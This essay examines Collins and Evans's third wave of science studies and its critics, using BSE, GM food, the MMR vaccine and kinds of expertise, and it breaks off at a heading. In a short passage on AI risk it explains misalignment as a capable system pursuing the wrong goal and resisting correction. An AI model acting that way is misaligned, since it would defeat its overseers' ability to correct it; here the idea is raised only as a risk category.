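# The third wave of science studies and the limits of lay input on AI risk

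## How science studies came to question expert authority

The third wave of science studies is a programme for deciding whose judgement should count on technical questions of public concern, such as whether beef is safe to eat or whether a country should prefer nuclear power to coal. Its founders, the Cardiff University sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, accepted in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002) that certified scientists should not decide such questions alone, but denied that everyone else is therefore equally qualified to judge them. Brian Wynne, a British scholar of risk and public attitudes to science, and Sheila Jasanoff, an American scholar of science and law, objected that Collins and Evans took for granted which question needed answering. The dispute is therefore about who may set the question as well as who may judge the facts. Both issues now bear on artificial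 intelligence (AI), where experts disagree about the dangers and most of the people who would suffer from them have no technical training.

All four scholars belong to a field that had spent about thirty years challenging the authority of experts, and their dispute is hard to understand without that history.

### The sociology of scientific knowledge

Science and technology studies (STS) is the academic study of how people make and use scientific knowledge and technology, and how both gain authority in society. In *Strife of Brian* (Antonsen and Nilsen, 2013), Wynne said the field grew partly out of a reaction against the military's hold on research. At the time, he said, more than half of the research and development budget in countries like the United States and Britain went to military work, and American forces were spraying the herbicide Agent Orange over Vietnam.

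The sociology of scientific knowledge is a smaller branch of STS, with early centres in Edinburgh, Bath (where Collins worked) and Paris. Older sociologists of science, above all Robert Merton, had studied scientific institutions and left the content of science to scientists, but the new branch examined the content itself. Its Edinburgh members drew heavily on the historian Thomas Kuhn, who had argued in the 1960s that scientists work within shared frameworks and that evidence alone does not determine when they abandon one for another. They also avoided open politics, which frustrated Wynne, who had joined them in 1971 after a doctorate in materials science.

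Their central finding was that method, experiment, observation and theory are not enough to end a scientific dispute. Collins's best-known example is the search for gravitational waves in the 1970s. A good detector registers the waves if they are there, but physicists disagreed about whether there were any waves strong enough for the instruments of the day to detect. Someone who found nothing could conclude either that there was nothing to find or that the apparatus was poor, and a rival's positive result could likewise come from real waves or a faulty detector. Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress. Scientists can say for certain which replications succeeded only after they have agreed on the answer.

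On this account, scientific disputes end partly through judgements about who is competent and whom to believe, and sometimes through politics in the ordinary sense. The historian Steven Shapin studied the quarrel in nineteenth-century Edinburgh over phrenology, the practice of reading character from the shape of the skull. He found that the brain features scientists there observed corresponded to their positions in the city's politics.

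Science studies found that evidence can rule out a great deal without being enough to settle a question, so competent people can still disagree. Scientists who attacked the field in the "science wars" of the 1990s often took this to mean that any belief is as good as any other, which does not follow. Wynne called that reading an atrocious misconstrual.

Wynne took the approach out of the laboratory and into public policy. In the early 1980s he worked at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, which scientists from both sides of the Cold War shared. The institute had published a large and influential study of the world's energy future, based on computer models with hundreds of parameters and thousands of variables. In Wynne's paraphrase, it said the world needed a new nuclear power station every two days for fifty years. Bill Keepin, a former member of the modelling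 group, worked out that the models added nothing to the results. Anyone could get from the chosen inputs to the outputs with a pocket calculator, and nothing validated the inputs. The study had presented a political commitment as the result of a calculation. Keepin and Wynne published the criticism in *Nature* in 1984. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist who had championed the study, sent their paper to colleagues in the field and reported that he could find nothing wrong with it. This account is Wynne's own, but other modellers could check the fault it describes.

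### Two waves

Collins and Evans compressed this history into two waves. In the first, during the 1950s and 1960s, social scientists aimed to explain and, in effect, reinforce the success of science. A good scientific training was thought to entitle a person to speak with authority in their own field and often in others. Since science seemed authoritative and beyond the ordinary person's reach, nobody could imagine technical decisions being made except from the top down. Kuhn's book started the decline of this outlook, which had ended as an academic movement by the end of the 1970s.

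The second wave, known as social constructivism, began in the early 1970s and is still going, according to Collins and Evans. Its members treated science as a social activity, asking how scientists reach agreement and how courts, schools and public inquiries use the result. When they discussed expertise, they tended to ask how people come to be labelled experts rather than what those people can do. Collins and Evans thought the second wave had been right about science, but complained that its members had become so good at breaking down distinctions that they could no longer tell experts from non-experts.

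Collins and Evans said they were simplifying "outrageously" in their historical sketch, apologised to the people whose work they were caricaturing, and wrote that their project did not depend on historical accuracy. Their own notes include some facts that don't fit the sketch. People opposed the power of science even in the heyday of the first wave, and a book called *Science Is a Sacred Cow* appeared in 1952. One referee insisted that showing the boundaries of expertise to be negotiable had nothing to do with letting just anyone have a say in expert decisions. Collins and Evans answered that many readers had concluded that anyone should have a say.

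Wynne's recollections point to another gap in the two-wave sketch. It moves from one theory of knowledge to the next, but he remembers early STS as full of people who wanted to know whom science was serving. The two waves are an adequate history of ideas about scientific truth, but they leave out that concern, which explains much of the field's distrust of expert authority and was the basis for Wynne's later arguments.

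### The deficit model

The first wave's picture of science lasted much longer outside the universities, along with a matching picture of the public. It held that people oppose a technology because they do not understand the science, and will accept it once someone explains the science to them. Critics named this the deficit model. In *Public Engagement as a Means of Restoring Public Trust in Science*, Wynne (2006) traced its first explicit statements to the fights over nuclear power in the 1970s. Scientists at that time began to distinguish the "real" risk they measured from the "perceived" risk the public responded to. They complained that people feared the routine emissions of power stations more than driving or cycling, which were more dangerous.

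In 1985 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, issued a report on the public understanding of science that treated ignorance as a threat to a society that depends on science. Surveys seemed to support this view. Jane Gregory, a scholar of science communication, recounts one in which over a third of respondents believed that the Sun goes round the Earth, and 46 per cent did not know whether DNA had to do with stars, rocks, computers or living things. By 1993 improving public understanding of science had become government policy. When Europeans turned against genetically modified (GM) crops later in the decade, pollsters found that more than 30 per cent of the public appeared to think that only GM tomatoes contain genes, and many scientists concluded that such ignorance explained the opposition.

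Nobody in the dispute denies public ignorance of science. Wynne's early criticisms took it for granted, and he remarked that scientists too are ignorant of most things. He rejected the inference that ignorance leads to opposition, and the surveys that Collins and Evans collected give him a good deal of support. The sharpest critics of particular technologies included groups with considerable scientific knowledge. In one American survey, 30 per cent of college graduates and 24 per cent of people who considered themselves very well informed about science opposed research on embryonic stem cells. These figures show that some informed people dissent, but showing that knowledge has no effect on attitudes would require a comparison with the less informed.

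Dissent was also selective, which a general failure to understand science does not explain well. In 2000 the British public worried about GM food but hardly at all about microwave ovens or replacement hips, though few people understand how any of them work. In a March 2001 poll, 65 per cent said they would generally trust scientists to tell the truth, against 20 per cent for government ministers. But trust in scientists dropped substantially when the question specified scientists working in government or industry. A ministry that sent out its scientists to reassure people could expect the public to distrust them too.

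### BSE, GM food and the problem of legitimacy

In Britain, two episodes did the most to discredit the deficit model. The first was bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, a fatal brain disease of cattle. Officials at first expected it to behave like scrapie, a similar disease of sheep not known to harm people. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, insisted that British beef was safe and, according to The Irish Times' *Avoiding a health scare led on to a national tragedy*, tried to demonstrate it by feeding a burger to his four-year-old daughter. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably passed to humans.

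Four years later, the official BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) found that the government had repeatedly told people that beef was safe and never told them that the perceived likelihood of transmission to humans had changed, though it had not concealed the growing evidence against the scrapie theory. *Science, governance and the ‘mad cow’ crisis* (2001) reported that the inquiry attributed this to a fear of alarmist over-reaction. Officials had in effect acted on the deficit model by managing the public's supposed irrationality instead of sharing their own doubts, and the people who doubted their reassurances turned out to have good reason.

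How far this counts against science rather than government is debatable. Sir David King, the government's chief scientific adviser, blamed procedures rather than the science. Collins and Evans pointed to slaughterhouses that seem not to have followed the rules on disposing of carcasses. Wynne accepted the damage but rejected the popular story that the public had trusted scientists before BSE. He thought people had long relied on experts grudgingly, with no way to avoid them.

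The second episode was the controversy over GM food, in which no disaster proved the doubters right. Researchers at Lancaster University, where Wynne worked, predicted the controversy in 1996, a year or two before it broke, by listening to ordinary people talk about the food industry and its regulators. Ministers and scientists kept answering that the crops were safe. Wynne reports that people in such studies commonly assumed there would be effects that nobody had foreseen, and wanted to know who would be answerable for them. Discussions of this kind reveal how people reason, but can't measure how common that reasoning is. They did show that explaining the genetics would not address the concerns of at least some opponents, and they inform Wynne's wider objection that public disputes are about more than facts.

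Technical decisions lose public acceptance when certified experts make them alone, which Collins and Evans called the problem of legitimacy. They explained it partly by timing, since politicians must usually decide before scientists have reached a consensus. Specialists involved in a dispute know how unsettled it is, while people further away hear a simplified version and think the matter is closed. Sociologists of science call this effect "distance lends enchantment". The public is used to seeing finished science and expects the same certainty while scientists are still arguing, so it loses confidence when experts contradict one another and change their minds.

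British institutions settled on dialogue as the remedy. In 2000 the science committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of Parliament, published *Science and Society*, which identified a "crisis of trust" and recommended that direct dialogue with the public become a normal part of making science policy. According to Hansard (2001), Parliament's official record, the inquiry's chair, Lord Jenkin, told the Lords a year later that the government had accepted almost all of the report's 26 recommendations. In the foreword to the Office of Science and Technology and the Wellcome Trust's *Science and the Public* (2000), the science minister and the trust's director wrote that most people now agreed the deficit model was less relevant. Wynne had been one of the Lords inquiry's two specialist advisers, which shows how much influence STS had gained since the 1970s but is also a reason not to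 treat the committee's agreement with him as independent confirmation.

One early model of dialogue was a 1999 conference on radioactive waste. Sixteen members of the public received a briefing, chose their own witnesses, questioned them in open session and wrote a report. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's *Science and Society* (2003) records a seminar at which the organisers said that many of the panel's recommendations had since entered government and industry policy. The panel members were annoyed that witnesses had not fully disclosed their ties to industry and campaign groups beforehand.

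At the seminar, Bill Durodié of King's College London objected that public dialogue demoralises experts, patronises the public and lets those in authority deflect blame. Wynne, who criticised from the opposite side, thought that institutions had publicly abandoned the deficit model but kept reinventing it, by claiming that the public lacked trust, an appreciation of the benefits or a grasp of how science works. Robert May, an earlier chief scientific adviser, had blamed an "erroneous expectation" that life can be free of risk; Wynne replied that there was hardly any evidence of such an expectation. *Future of Science Governance* (2011), a review, lends his scepticism some support, since it found that the effect of official dialogues on the institutions that commissioned them was unclear.

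Dialogue also left a gap in the theory, which Collins and Evans set out to fill. If certified experts should not judge alone, someone has to say who else should take part and where to draw the limit.

### Risks from AI

AI raises the same difficulties, but its dangers are harder to pin down than those of beef. Discussions of AI risk commonly begin with misuse and accidents. Misuse means using a system unethically, for instance to fake a video of a politician. Accidents happen when a system behaves in ways nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Misalignment, in which a system pursues something other than what its developers wanted, could count as an accident on this definition, but researchers often treat it separately because a highly capable system might pursue the wrong goal competently and resist correction. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019)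 added structural risk, which arises from the incentives and social arrangements around a technology. Its historical example was the European railways before the First World War. On one interpretation, which historians still debate, interlocking timetables forced governments into rapid, all-or-nothing mobilisation and helped cause the war, although the trains ran as their builders intended.

These categories overlap, and which one people see depends on what they ask. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive.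 Determining what the sensors registered takes people who can read the car's data, but their skill does not settle whether the inquiry should be about sensors or about a company competing with its rivals on public roads. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted social scientists and historians to join engineers in thinking about such cases. That would bring in more kinds of experts, but it leaves open what part non-experts should play.

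## Collins and Evans's argument for limiting who judges technical questions

Collins and Evans asked how far participation in technical judgement should reach, which they called the problem of extension. They argued that leaving decisions to the widest public risked technological paralysis, while leaving them to the best experts invited popular opposition. They conceded that in 2002 it was usually still more urgent to stop qualified experts from handing down verdicts in secret. They described their own problem as academic, though it might become practical later.

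Collins and Evans argue that politicians have to decide before scientists agree, and that thirty years of sociology have made it hard to justify trusting scientists by saying they have special access to the truth. If "expert" is only a label that people give one another, nobody can tell who the experts are until the dispute is over, which is too late for the politicians. Collins and Evans therefore conclude that there is no limit on who can take part in technical judgement unless expertise is real, meaning that a person has it or lacks it whatever others call them.

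### From slow science to real expertise

The claim about timing is the easiest to accept. In the BSE crisis, even saying nothing about beef would have been a choice. The timing also explains why the third wave needed a different method from the second. Second-wave sociologists asked how scientists reach a consensus, and they had to treat both sides of a dispute alike to avoid assuming the outcome. Collins and Evans asked how to make decisions that depend on science before scientists reach one, and treating both sides alike doesn't help anyone choose between them.

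Collins and Evans did not deny that scientists find things out, but they asked why anyone should give scientists' advice special weight if scientists' special access to the truth is no longer clear. They called this the pressing intellectual problem of the age. They answered that someone who has spent years working on a problem has a better claim to be heard about it than someone who has not, even though both may turn out to be wrong. Experience is a useful criterion because people can apply it during a dispute, before anyone can check who is right.

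It is hard to say who has the relevant experience. Referees of an early draft objected that, on principles Collins had helped to establish, observers can identify the experts in a dispute only "after the dust has settled", when it is clear whose claims won. Collins and Evans called this problem the expert's regress, after the experimenter's regress that Collins had found among gravitational-wave physicists.

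Without trying to refute the regress, Collins and Evans replied that it does not help politicians, who have to choose advisers now and always do choose some. They added that politicians make history with these choices instead of reflecting on it, and that sociologists, as specialists in how knowledge works, might have a duty to join in. Their reply shows that somebody must pick the experts early but leaves open whether anyone can pick them well.

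Collins and Evans's argument needed evidence that expertise is more than a label, and they found it in their own field. Sociologists of science had always treated laboratory skill as a real thing that one scientist can pass on, or fail to pass on, to another. They also had to learn a good deal of a science before they could study the people who practised it. Collins managed this with gravitational waves but failed completely with amorphous semiconductors, a class of electronic materials, and calling him knowledgeable would not have helped. The example is good evidence that competence exists before anyone confers a title, but it does not show which competence is relevant to a public dispute, and the parties often disagree about that.

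Collins and Evans began drawing their boundary with the core-set, the group of perhaps a dozen scientists whose own experiments or theories bear directly on a dispute. These scientists belong because of what they have worked on, since they hold no certificate that others in their discipline lack. If experience qualifies them, it can also qualify people without any certificate, and Collins and Evans went on to classify the kinds of expertise such people might have. The same reasoning excludes most scientists, who have no more authority on a technical question outside their own specialism than any other citizen. The new boundary therefore separates specialists of every kind from everyone else, rather than scientists from the public as the first wave had done.

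### Did anyone want participation without limit?

The problem of extension would be less serious if nobody had proposed letting everyone judge, and Collins and Evans named no one who had. Their survey of the field includes several people who had drawn limits. Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of science and technology policy, wrote that participation was not in itself a citizen's right and that people had to earn it by making specific claims about the issues. Participants at a European Union workshop on "democratising expertise" emphasised that they did not mean majority voting in science. Even Wynne, as Collins and Evans read him, included people because of their involvement in a particular setting, such as living beside a nuclear plant.

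Collins and Evans did find colleagues who generalized too quickly from what a small group knows to what the public knows. Hilary Arksey had studied people with repetitive strain injury, who know things about living with the condition that their doctors do not. Collins and Evans accepted this, but thought she then credited the public in general with similar skill. Simon Locke, another critic, held that ordinary people already understood much of what sociologists had to say about science. Collins and Evans suspected that he was mistaking cynicism for understanding, since distrusting a scientist is easier than evaluating the science.

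In a later summary, Collins and Evans wrote that the dominant view in STS at the time, which they had challenged, was that the troubles of science in policy could be solved by giving experts less influence and ordinary citizens more rights. Someone could hold that view about Britain during the BSE crisis and still expect those rights to have a limit. The charge that the field wanted to extend them without limit therefore does not accurately describe what its members wanted.

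The argument works better as a point of logic. A theory with no criterion for expertise gives no grounds for saying that someone lacks it, whatever the theory's supporters intend. Participation has practical limits, since a citizens' panel has a fixed number of seats and a judge decides who may testify. But a shortage of seats is no reason to think that panel members know more than people outside the panel.

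Collins and Evans also asked why people who wanted more participation in science seldom asked for it elsewhere. In Britain a committee made up largely of economists sets interest rates, and few Americans wanted to replace Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, with a more participatory process. The comparison shows that democracies can tolerate expert bodies, but it is weaker as a defence of them, because others set the target that the British committee works towards.

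Fifteen years later they made the charge more forcefully. The STS scholar Sergio Sismondo had written that the field bore no responsibility for "post-truth" politics, in which leaders treat facts as matters of convenience. He said his colleagues had argued that scientific facts could have been otherwise, but very rarely that they could easily have been. Collins, Evans and Weinel (2017) replied in *STS as science or politics?* that propagandists work hard too, and that much of what STS scholars had said was consistent with post-truth politics, whatever they had intended. This is probably true but proves little, because almost any serious criticism of experts is consistent with populism, including Collins's own early work, as he and his co-authors accepted.

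### A preference for science

To show that limits were possible, Collins and Evans began with the sciences furthest from public life. They thought nearly everyone in a Western society would agree that only physicists with the right equipment or theoretical knowledge should decide whether a detector has registered gravitational waves. So even the sociologists who had spent decades exposing non-scientific influences on science had already accepted a partial limit.

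One of the referees, the sociologist Steven Yearley, tested this argument on the artist Tracey Emin's unmade bed, which the Tate Gallery in London had exhibited. Most people felt entitled to an opinion about it. Yearley suggested that, by the same reasoning, only people with training and enough experience of galleries were competent to judge the bed, and he asked whether only they should judge art. Accepting that conclusion requires assuming that artworks have a real quality which trained people detect. Yearley said that restricting judgement in science required the same assumption, and that the second wave had made its discoveries by refusing to make that assumption.

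Collins and Evans assumed that people with experience of an obscure specialism are the best judges of what counts as true within it, and agreed that this assumption was untypical of the second wave. They gave no proof of it, writing instead that "this is the kind of society we like". They called this a preference for the "form of life" of Western science, the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's phrase for the shared practices that give people's words and judgements their sense. They compared the preference to a moral judgement, which a person may be unable to justify beyond a certain point but must still take responsibility for.

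Collins and Evans offered a reason for treating the bed differently. Artists make art for people to experience, so practised viewers, such as critics, may judge it better than other artists do. Scientists do not write papers for readers to interpret as they please. Collins and Evans suggested that it is reasonable to say "I may not know much about art, but I know what I like", but not to say the same about science.

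This argument is persuasive about gravitational waves, but Collins and Evans said themselves that the preference for a narrow circle of judges does not simply carry over to science that affects the public. People who eat beef or live near a reactor have a stake in the science, though they are not an audience for it in the way that gallery visitors are for art. The argument is therefore strongest where hardly anyone had asked for a wider circle of judges, and Collins and Evans had to extend it from there to the disputes that had prompted it.

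A preference also gives people who do not share it no reason to accept the argument. This problem is most serious when deciding which fields count. Collins and Evans wanted to exclude astrologers, but experience alone would qualify them, since their skill takes years to master and outsiders could not imitate it. Collins and Evans ruled them out because their knowledge does not connect with that of any relevant core-set, whereas a sheep farmer's knowledge connects with that of a scientist studying radioactivity in the soil. They called these remarks "groping" and the underlying problem unresolved. Most readers will agree with them about astrology, but in a live controversy the dispute may be about whether a group's knowledge connects with the science.

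In later work they tried to make the preference less arbitrary. *Three Dimensions of Expertise*, a Cardiff University web page on the programme, describes the older philosophers' rules for good science, such as testing claims against evidence that could refute them, as aspirations that characterise science even though scientists often break them. Collins and colleagues called their mature position elective modernism, the view that people should choose science even where its practical benefits do not justify the choice. They added that their critics had already chosen it, since STS scholars award degrees, referee one another's papers and are horrified when tobacco companies pay scientists to manufacture a controversy, which would make no sense if science were simply politics. The tobacco example shows that the critics distinguish honest inquiry from corrupt inquiry, but people who make that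 distinction can still disagree about who should take part.

In *Constructing Expertise*, Rip (2003) accepted that studying a science from the inside was valid, but argued that core-sets were a poor starting point for the problem. A broader sociology would explain how such specialised sciences take shape and how people maintain the protected spaces in which they grow. A core-set of gravitational-wave physicists exists because somebody paid for detectors and universities gave people years to work on them. If nobody has paid for research on a hazard, there may be no core-set to consult, or only one assembled by an industry with a stake in the matter. Collins and Evans had acknowledged that other starting points were possible and said that they chose this one partly because they knew it well. Their theory can identify the specialists who exist at the time of a decision, but it does not explain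 why those specialists exist and others do not.

### Two crashes in 1984

Collins and Evans complained that second-wave studies of experts and the public all led to a recommendation for more participation. This made them uncomfortable because it suggested that the researchers' politics had come before their analysis. They wanted a theory that could support less participation, and they illustrated it with two public demonstrations that Collins had studied.

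On 17 July 1984 the Central Electricity Generating Board, which ran Britain's nuclear power stations, crashed a train at high speed into a flask of the type it used to carry spent nuclear fuel, in front of invited spectators and television cameras. The flask survived intact, and the board's chairman, Sir Walter Marshall, said that anyone not convinced by this would not be convinced by anything. On 1 December that year NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration flew a remotely controlled Boeing 720 into the ground in California. It carried 75 dummies and a full load of anti-misting kerosene, a fuel meant to prevent the fires that kill people in otherwise survivable crashes. Fire destroyed most of the aircraft, and newspapers reported that the fuel had failed.

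Specialists rejected the obvious conclusion in both cases. Greenpeace experts pointed out that the board had removed the flask wagon's wheels, which could have dug into the ground and made the impact worse, and that there were no rails beyond the point of collision that might have pierced the flask. Experts from ICI, which made the kerosene, said that the aircraft had crashed harder than planned and that a steel pylon had entered one of the engines. They added that the fire was less severe than it looked, that some passengers could have escaped, and that unburned fuel had helped to cool the flames at first.

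Collins and Evans concluded that the spectators did not know enough to interpret either test, and that treating them as judges had closed the discussion before specialists could analyse the results. When Collins showed the train film to university staff and asked them to criticise it, the staff always missed the features that Greenpeace's experts had pointed out, although these were visible on the screen. In a better process, only certified experts would have interpreted the tests, including experts representing environmental and safety groups. Collins and Evans noted the irony that environmentalists, who usually want more public participation, would have gained from less in the case of the flask.

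The cases show that people can see an experiment without understanding it, but they are less convincing as examples of too much participation. Nobody had asked the spectators to help design the tests or question the people who ran them. The electricity board had put on a show and told them what it meant, and many of them seem not to have believed Marshall. A person with no training can see why the missing wheels matter once a specialist mentions them, so an open hearing with rival experts might have corrected the mistake as well as a closed one. The specialists also had their own interests, as campaigners against nuclear transport or makers of the fuel, so nobody could judge how far to trust them from their expertise alone.

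Collins and Evans considered it a strength that their theory sometimes supported more participation and sometimes less. This gives some reason to doubt that they had chosen their conclusion in advance, though the theory's answers could still be wrong. They also listed cases where members of the public or campaigners had been mistaken. American users of a worthless battery additive lobbied so hard for it that the head of the National Bureau of Standards temporarily lost his job, and citizens' groups campaigned for Laetrile, a useless cancer treatment. The list also includes the fall in measles vaccination then under way in Britain.

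### The MMR vaccine

Britain introduced a combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) into its routine childhood programme in 1988. In the early 1990s some parents came to believe that the vaccine had given their children a condition involving autism and bowel disease. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield, a gastroenterologist at the Royal Free Hospital in London, published a clinical study with colleagues that seemed to support them. Larger studies of whole populations, published from 1999 onwards, found no link. The government held a high-level summit on regaining public confidence. Mayor reported in *The MMR saga* that it also announced a major publicity campaign to reassure parents. Uptake kept falling in many areas. In *'MMR talk' and vaccination choices*, Poltorak, Leach and colleagues (2005) put uptake among two-year-olds in early 2004 at 79.8 per cent in the United Kingdom and 71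 per cent in Brighton and Hove, on the south coast of England.

MMR does not cause autism, and the parents' experience could not have shown that it did. Children have the injection at about the age when signs of autism become noticeable, so in a country that vaccinates most children, some will show their first signs soon afterwards even if the vaccine is harmless. Researchers have to compare large numbers of children to find out whether the vaccine adds any cases. Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2025), in *Virtual diversity revisited*, pointed out that autism had not detectably increased in countries that adopted MMR. They wrote that seeing the symptoms shortly after the injection is emotionally overwhelming for a parent but statistically meaningless.

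This is the best case for the third wave's boundary. The parents' long experience of their own children taught them things no doctor knew, but it was not evidence about the rate of autism in a population. The case depends little, however, on the premise that politics moves faster than science, because by 2002 the suggested link had almost no support among scientists. The problem was that many parents did not accept the specialists' conclusion.

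In the same reply, Collins and colleagues said that the MMR revolt had partly triggered the 2002 article. They wrote that STS scholars "led by Sheila Jasanoff and Brian Wynne" had found themselves supporting the parents who were convinced of a link. Nobody in the field, they said, had publicly reconsidered, even though measles had since returned and Wakefield's financial interests and unethical behaviour had come to light.

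The evidence for the accusation is thin. Collins and colleagues say it rests on their experience as participants in the debates. Collins recalled a conference panel in Tokyo in 2010 at which Wynne spoke, and Evans had notes from a workshop at Lancaster University in March 2008. According to the notes, Wynne and another scholar, Jerome Ravetz, said that worried parents were asking "relevant questions" which others were unreasonably dismissing. These accounts may be accurate, but Wynne and Ravetz could have considered the questions relevant and still answered no. Both meetings also took place years after the article that the revolt is supposed to have prompted. The only evidence Collins and colleagues gave about Jasanoff was a quotation from a later talk, in which she called the authority of expert institutions political. The quoted passage does not mention vaccines.

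They also cited two publications as taking a similar view, and these state the opposing case directly. Leach (2005), in *MMR mobilisation*, drew on national events, interviews and a parents' support group in Brighton. She objected to commentators who dismissed the parents as emotional or misinformed, and described their work as "citizen science". On her account, the parents and their allies relied on research into individual sick children and cared about each child's health and a parent's right to choose, while their opponents relied on population studies and wanted enough children vaccinated to stop the diseases from spreading.

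Poltorak and colleagues studied mothers in two Brighton neighbourhoods, one poorer and one more middle-class, and interviewed 23 of them at length. Twelve had gone ahead with MMR or intended to. The sample was too small and informal to represent the city, but the interviews count against the idea that refusal came simply from ignorance. Some of the mothers were health professionals, and not all of these accepted vaccination without question. Mothers talked about difficult births, illnesses in the family, earlier dealings with doctors and what they saw as their child's particular strengths and weaknesses, and an information campaign about average risks did not address most of these concerns.

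Neither publication tries to show that the vaccine causes autism. Leach wanted to explain why the argument had not ended, and she does explain why official reassurance worked so badly. But she also wrote that the categories of lay knowledge and expert science "dissolve" when seen this way, leaving the contrast between clinical and population studies. This is very close to what Collins and Evans had warned against. The two kinds of study are not equally good at answering the question of cause, because a few clinical cases can suggest a link, but researchers then need comparisons across many children to test it. An account that treats them as rival framings would give little help to a reader deciding whether to vaccinate a child.

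Poltorak and colleagues recorded a more specific reply from some parents and scientists, who said that the population studies had counted autism in general, while these children had a distinct disease. This was a fair question to raise, because overall figures can hide a very rare effect. Parents could ask it, and their observations might have helped researchers define the supposed disease, but finding out whether it existed and whether the vaccine caused it took medical and statistical skill. On this point, Wynne's reported remark is compatible with the third wave's boundary.

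The parents also made demands that studies of autism rates could not settle. Some asked for separate measles, mumps and rubella vaccines, and people argued over whether the National Health Service should provide them, leave them to private clinics or refuse them. Vaccination in Britain was voluntary, and the government was promoting patient choice in the rest of the health service. Leach observed that a parent who fears for one child and an official who wants to protect all children can reach different conclusions about what to do.

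## Kinds of expertise and how people acquire them

The MMR dispute showed that people can have long experience that does not equip them to answer a particular question. Anyone who relies on experience therefore has to work out what each kind of experience enables a person to do. Collins and Evans started with their own fieldwork among scientists.

### Contributory, interactional and referred expertise

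Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a specialist field and add to it. Interactional expertise is enough fluency in the field's language to make sound judgements about the work without being able to do it. Collins has had both, in different fields. He could discuss gravitational waves with physicists over dinner, but he could not do their calculations or help build their apparatus. He learned enough about research on people who claimed to bend metal by paranormal means to publish a contribution to it in *Nature* in 1975.

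In 2002 Collins and Evans asked only that a person with interactional expertise be able to talk interestingly with specialists and carry out a sociological analysis. In *Expertise Revisited I* (2015), they called that treatment superficial and set a much higher standard, which required a person to understand the field as well as its practitioners do for the purpose of making technical judgements. The change matters for public decisions because someone who can only follow a conversation has a weak claim to advise a government.

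Readers of good popular science may wrongly feel that they have interactional expertise. Collins illustrated the difference with an argument he had in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to detect gravitational waves using instruments with four-kilometre arms. Drawing on the views of a disaffected LIGO scientist, Collins maintained that the team still needed basic research on noise, the disturbances that can hide a signal. Barish answered that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise to about the required level, and that arms a hundred times longer would provide the remaining sensitivity.

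Most people who follow this explanation will think Barish had won. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which the large detectors would need in order to run with more light. It had not, and Barish agreed that adding it could introduce new noise, though he regarded this as a tedious technical problem rather than a fundamental one. In his written commentary, Collins invited readers to think of a reply before he revealed his own. He suggested that those who could not had less interactional expertise than he had, however clear the explanation had seemed. He had an insider's arguments to draw on, but he still had to find a relevant reply in the middle of a conversation.

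Managers of large scientific projects don't fit neatly into either category. They can't do the specialist work of every field they coordinate, but they understand more than a visiting sociologist does. Collins and Evans explained the difference by referred expertise, which comes from having done comparable work in a related science. They named it after referred pain, such as pain in the leg caused by a back injury. The managers of the gravitational-wave project came from high-energy physics and knew from experience what contributing to a science involves. Some of the scientists under them thought that high-energy physics was too different to be a good guide, and one complained that after two years the project manager still didn't know what detecting the waves meant. Collins and Evans also mentioned an apparent counterexample, General Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project to build the atomic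 bomb, so experience of a related science may help a manager without being essential.

### Experts without certificates

People can have any of these abilities without a degree in the subject. Collins and Evans used the term "experience-based expert" for someone whose specialist ability comes from practice and is not certified. The term describes how people learned, while "contributory" and "interactional" describe what they can do, so an experience-based expert may also be a contributory expert. Stage magicians, for example, know a great deal about trickery, so scientists brought them in to examine parapsychology and Jacques Benveniste's claims about homeopathy. Collins and Evans thought this could be a sensible use of specialist skill, but they also suspected that some scientists wanted a quick public rejection without doing the experiments.

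Collins and Evans reserved the term "expertise" for specialist abilities that other people lack, because experience alone does not make someone an expert. Many people have spent years lying in bed in the morning, for example, but nobody gains a skill from it, since anyone could do it without practice.

Other scholars, including Arksey, wrote of "lay expertise". Collins and Evans rejected the phrase as a contradiction, since their dictionary defined a layman as someone who is not an expert. They also worried that it makes it easy to conclude that anyone can be an expert. The groups in these studies, such as the people with repetitive strain injury whom Arksey studied, were small and had unusual experience. Collins and Evans thought that "lay expertise", if it had a use at all, would better describe abilities that nearly everyone has, such as speaking a language.

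### Judging the experts

Collins and Evans used "discrimination" to mean the ability to judge experts by their conduct and standing. It involves asking whether a scientist has the right experience, has made unreliable claims before, or stands to gain from being believed. Unlike interactional expertise, it requires hardly any understanding of the science. Martin Fleischmann, who helped found cold fusion research, knew far more about the subject than nearly everyone who rejected cold fusion, and he continued to believe in it. Newspaper readers could still sensibly reject it because they had heard that other scientists had tried it without success.

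Specialists also judge one another in this way. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins 2016) describes a 1996 paper by Joseph Weber, whose claims had started the controversy over gravitational waves. Weber reported a correlation between bursts of gamma rays and the waves he believed he had found years earlier. Collins asked physicists what they thought of the paper and found that he was the only person who had read it. Weber's credibility had fallen so low that his colleagues ignored him. The paper looks respectable to an outsider, and in 2015 it passed the automatic screening of an online archive of physics papers.

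People who read the science without knowing its authors' standing can make serious mistakes. Thabo Mbeki, as president of South Africa, decided with his parliament's support not to distribute antiretroviral drugs during a growing AIDS epidemic, saying research showed they were unsafe and ineffective. Many babies were born with HIV, and the drugs could have reduced that number. Mbeki could find a debate about the drugs on the internet, but the scientists who opposed them could no longer publish in regular journals. Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2024), in *Virtual diversity*, argued that he needed better social judgement about who the relevant experts were.

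In both the cold fusion and antiretroviral drug cases, most scientists had already agreed. Discrimination is less helpful in an early dispute, when there is no consensus to recognise, and Collins and Evans designed their theory for early disputes. People may still have good reason at that stage to distrust an organisation that has misled them before, as farmers in the north of England did in 1986.

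### The Cumbrian sheep farmers

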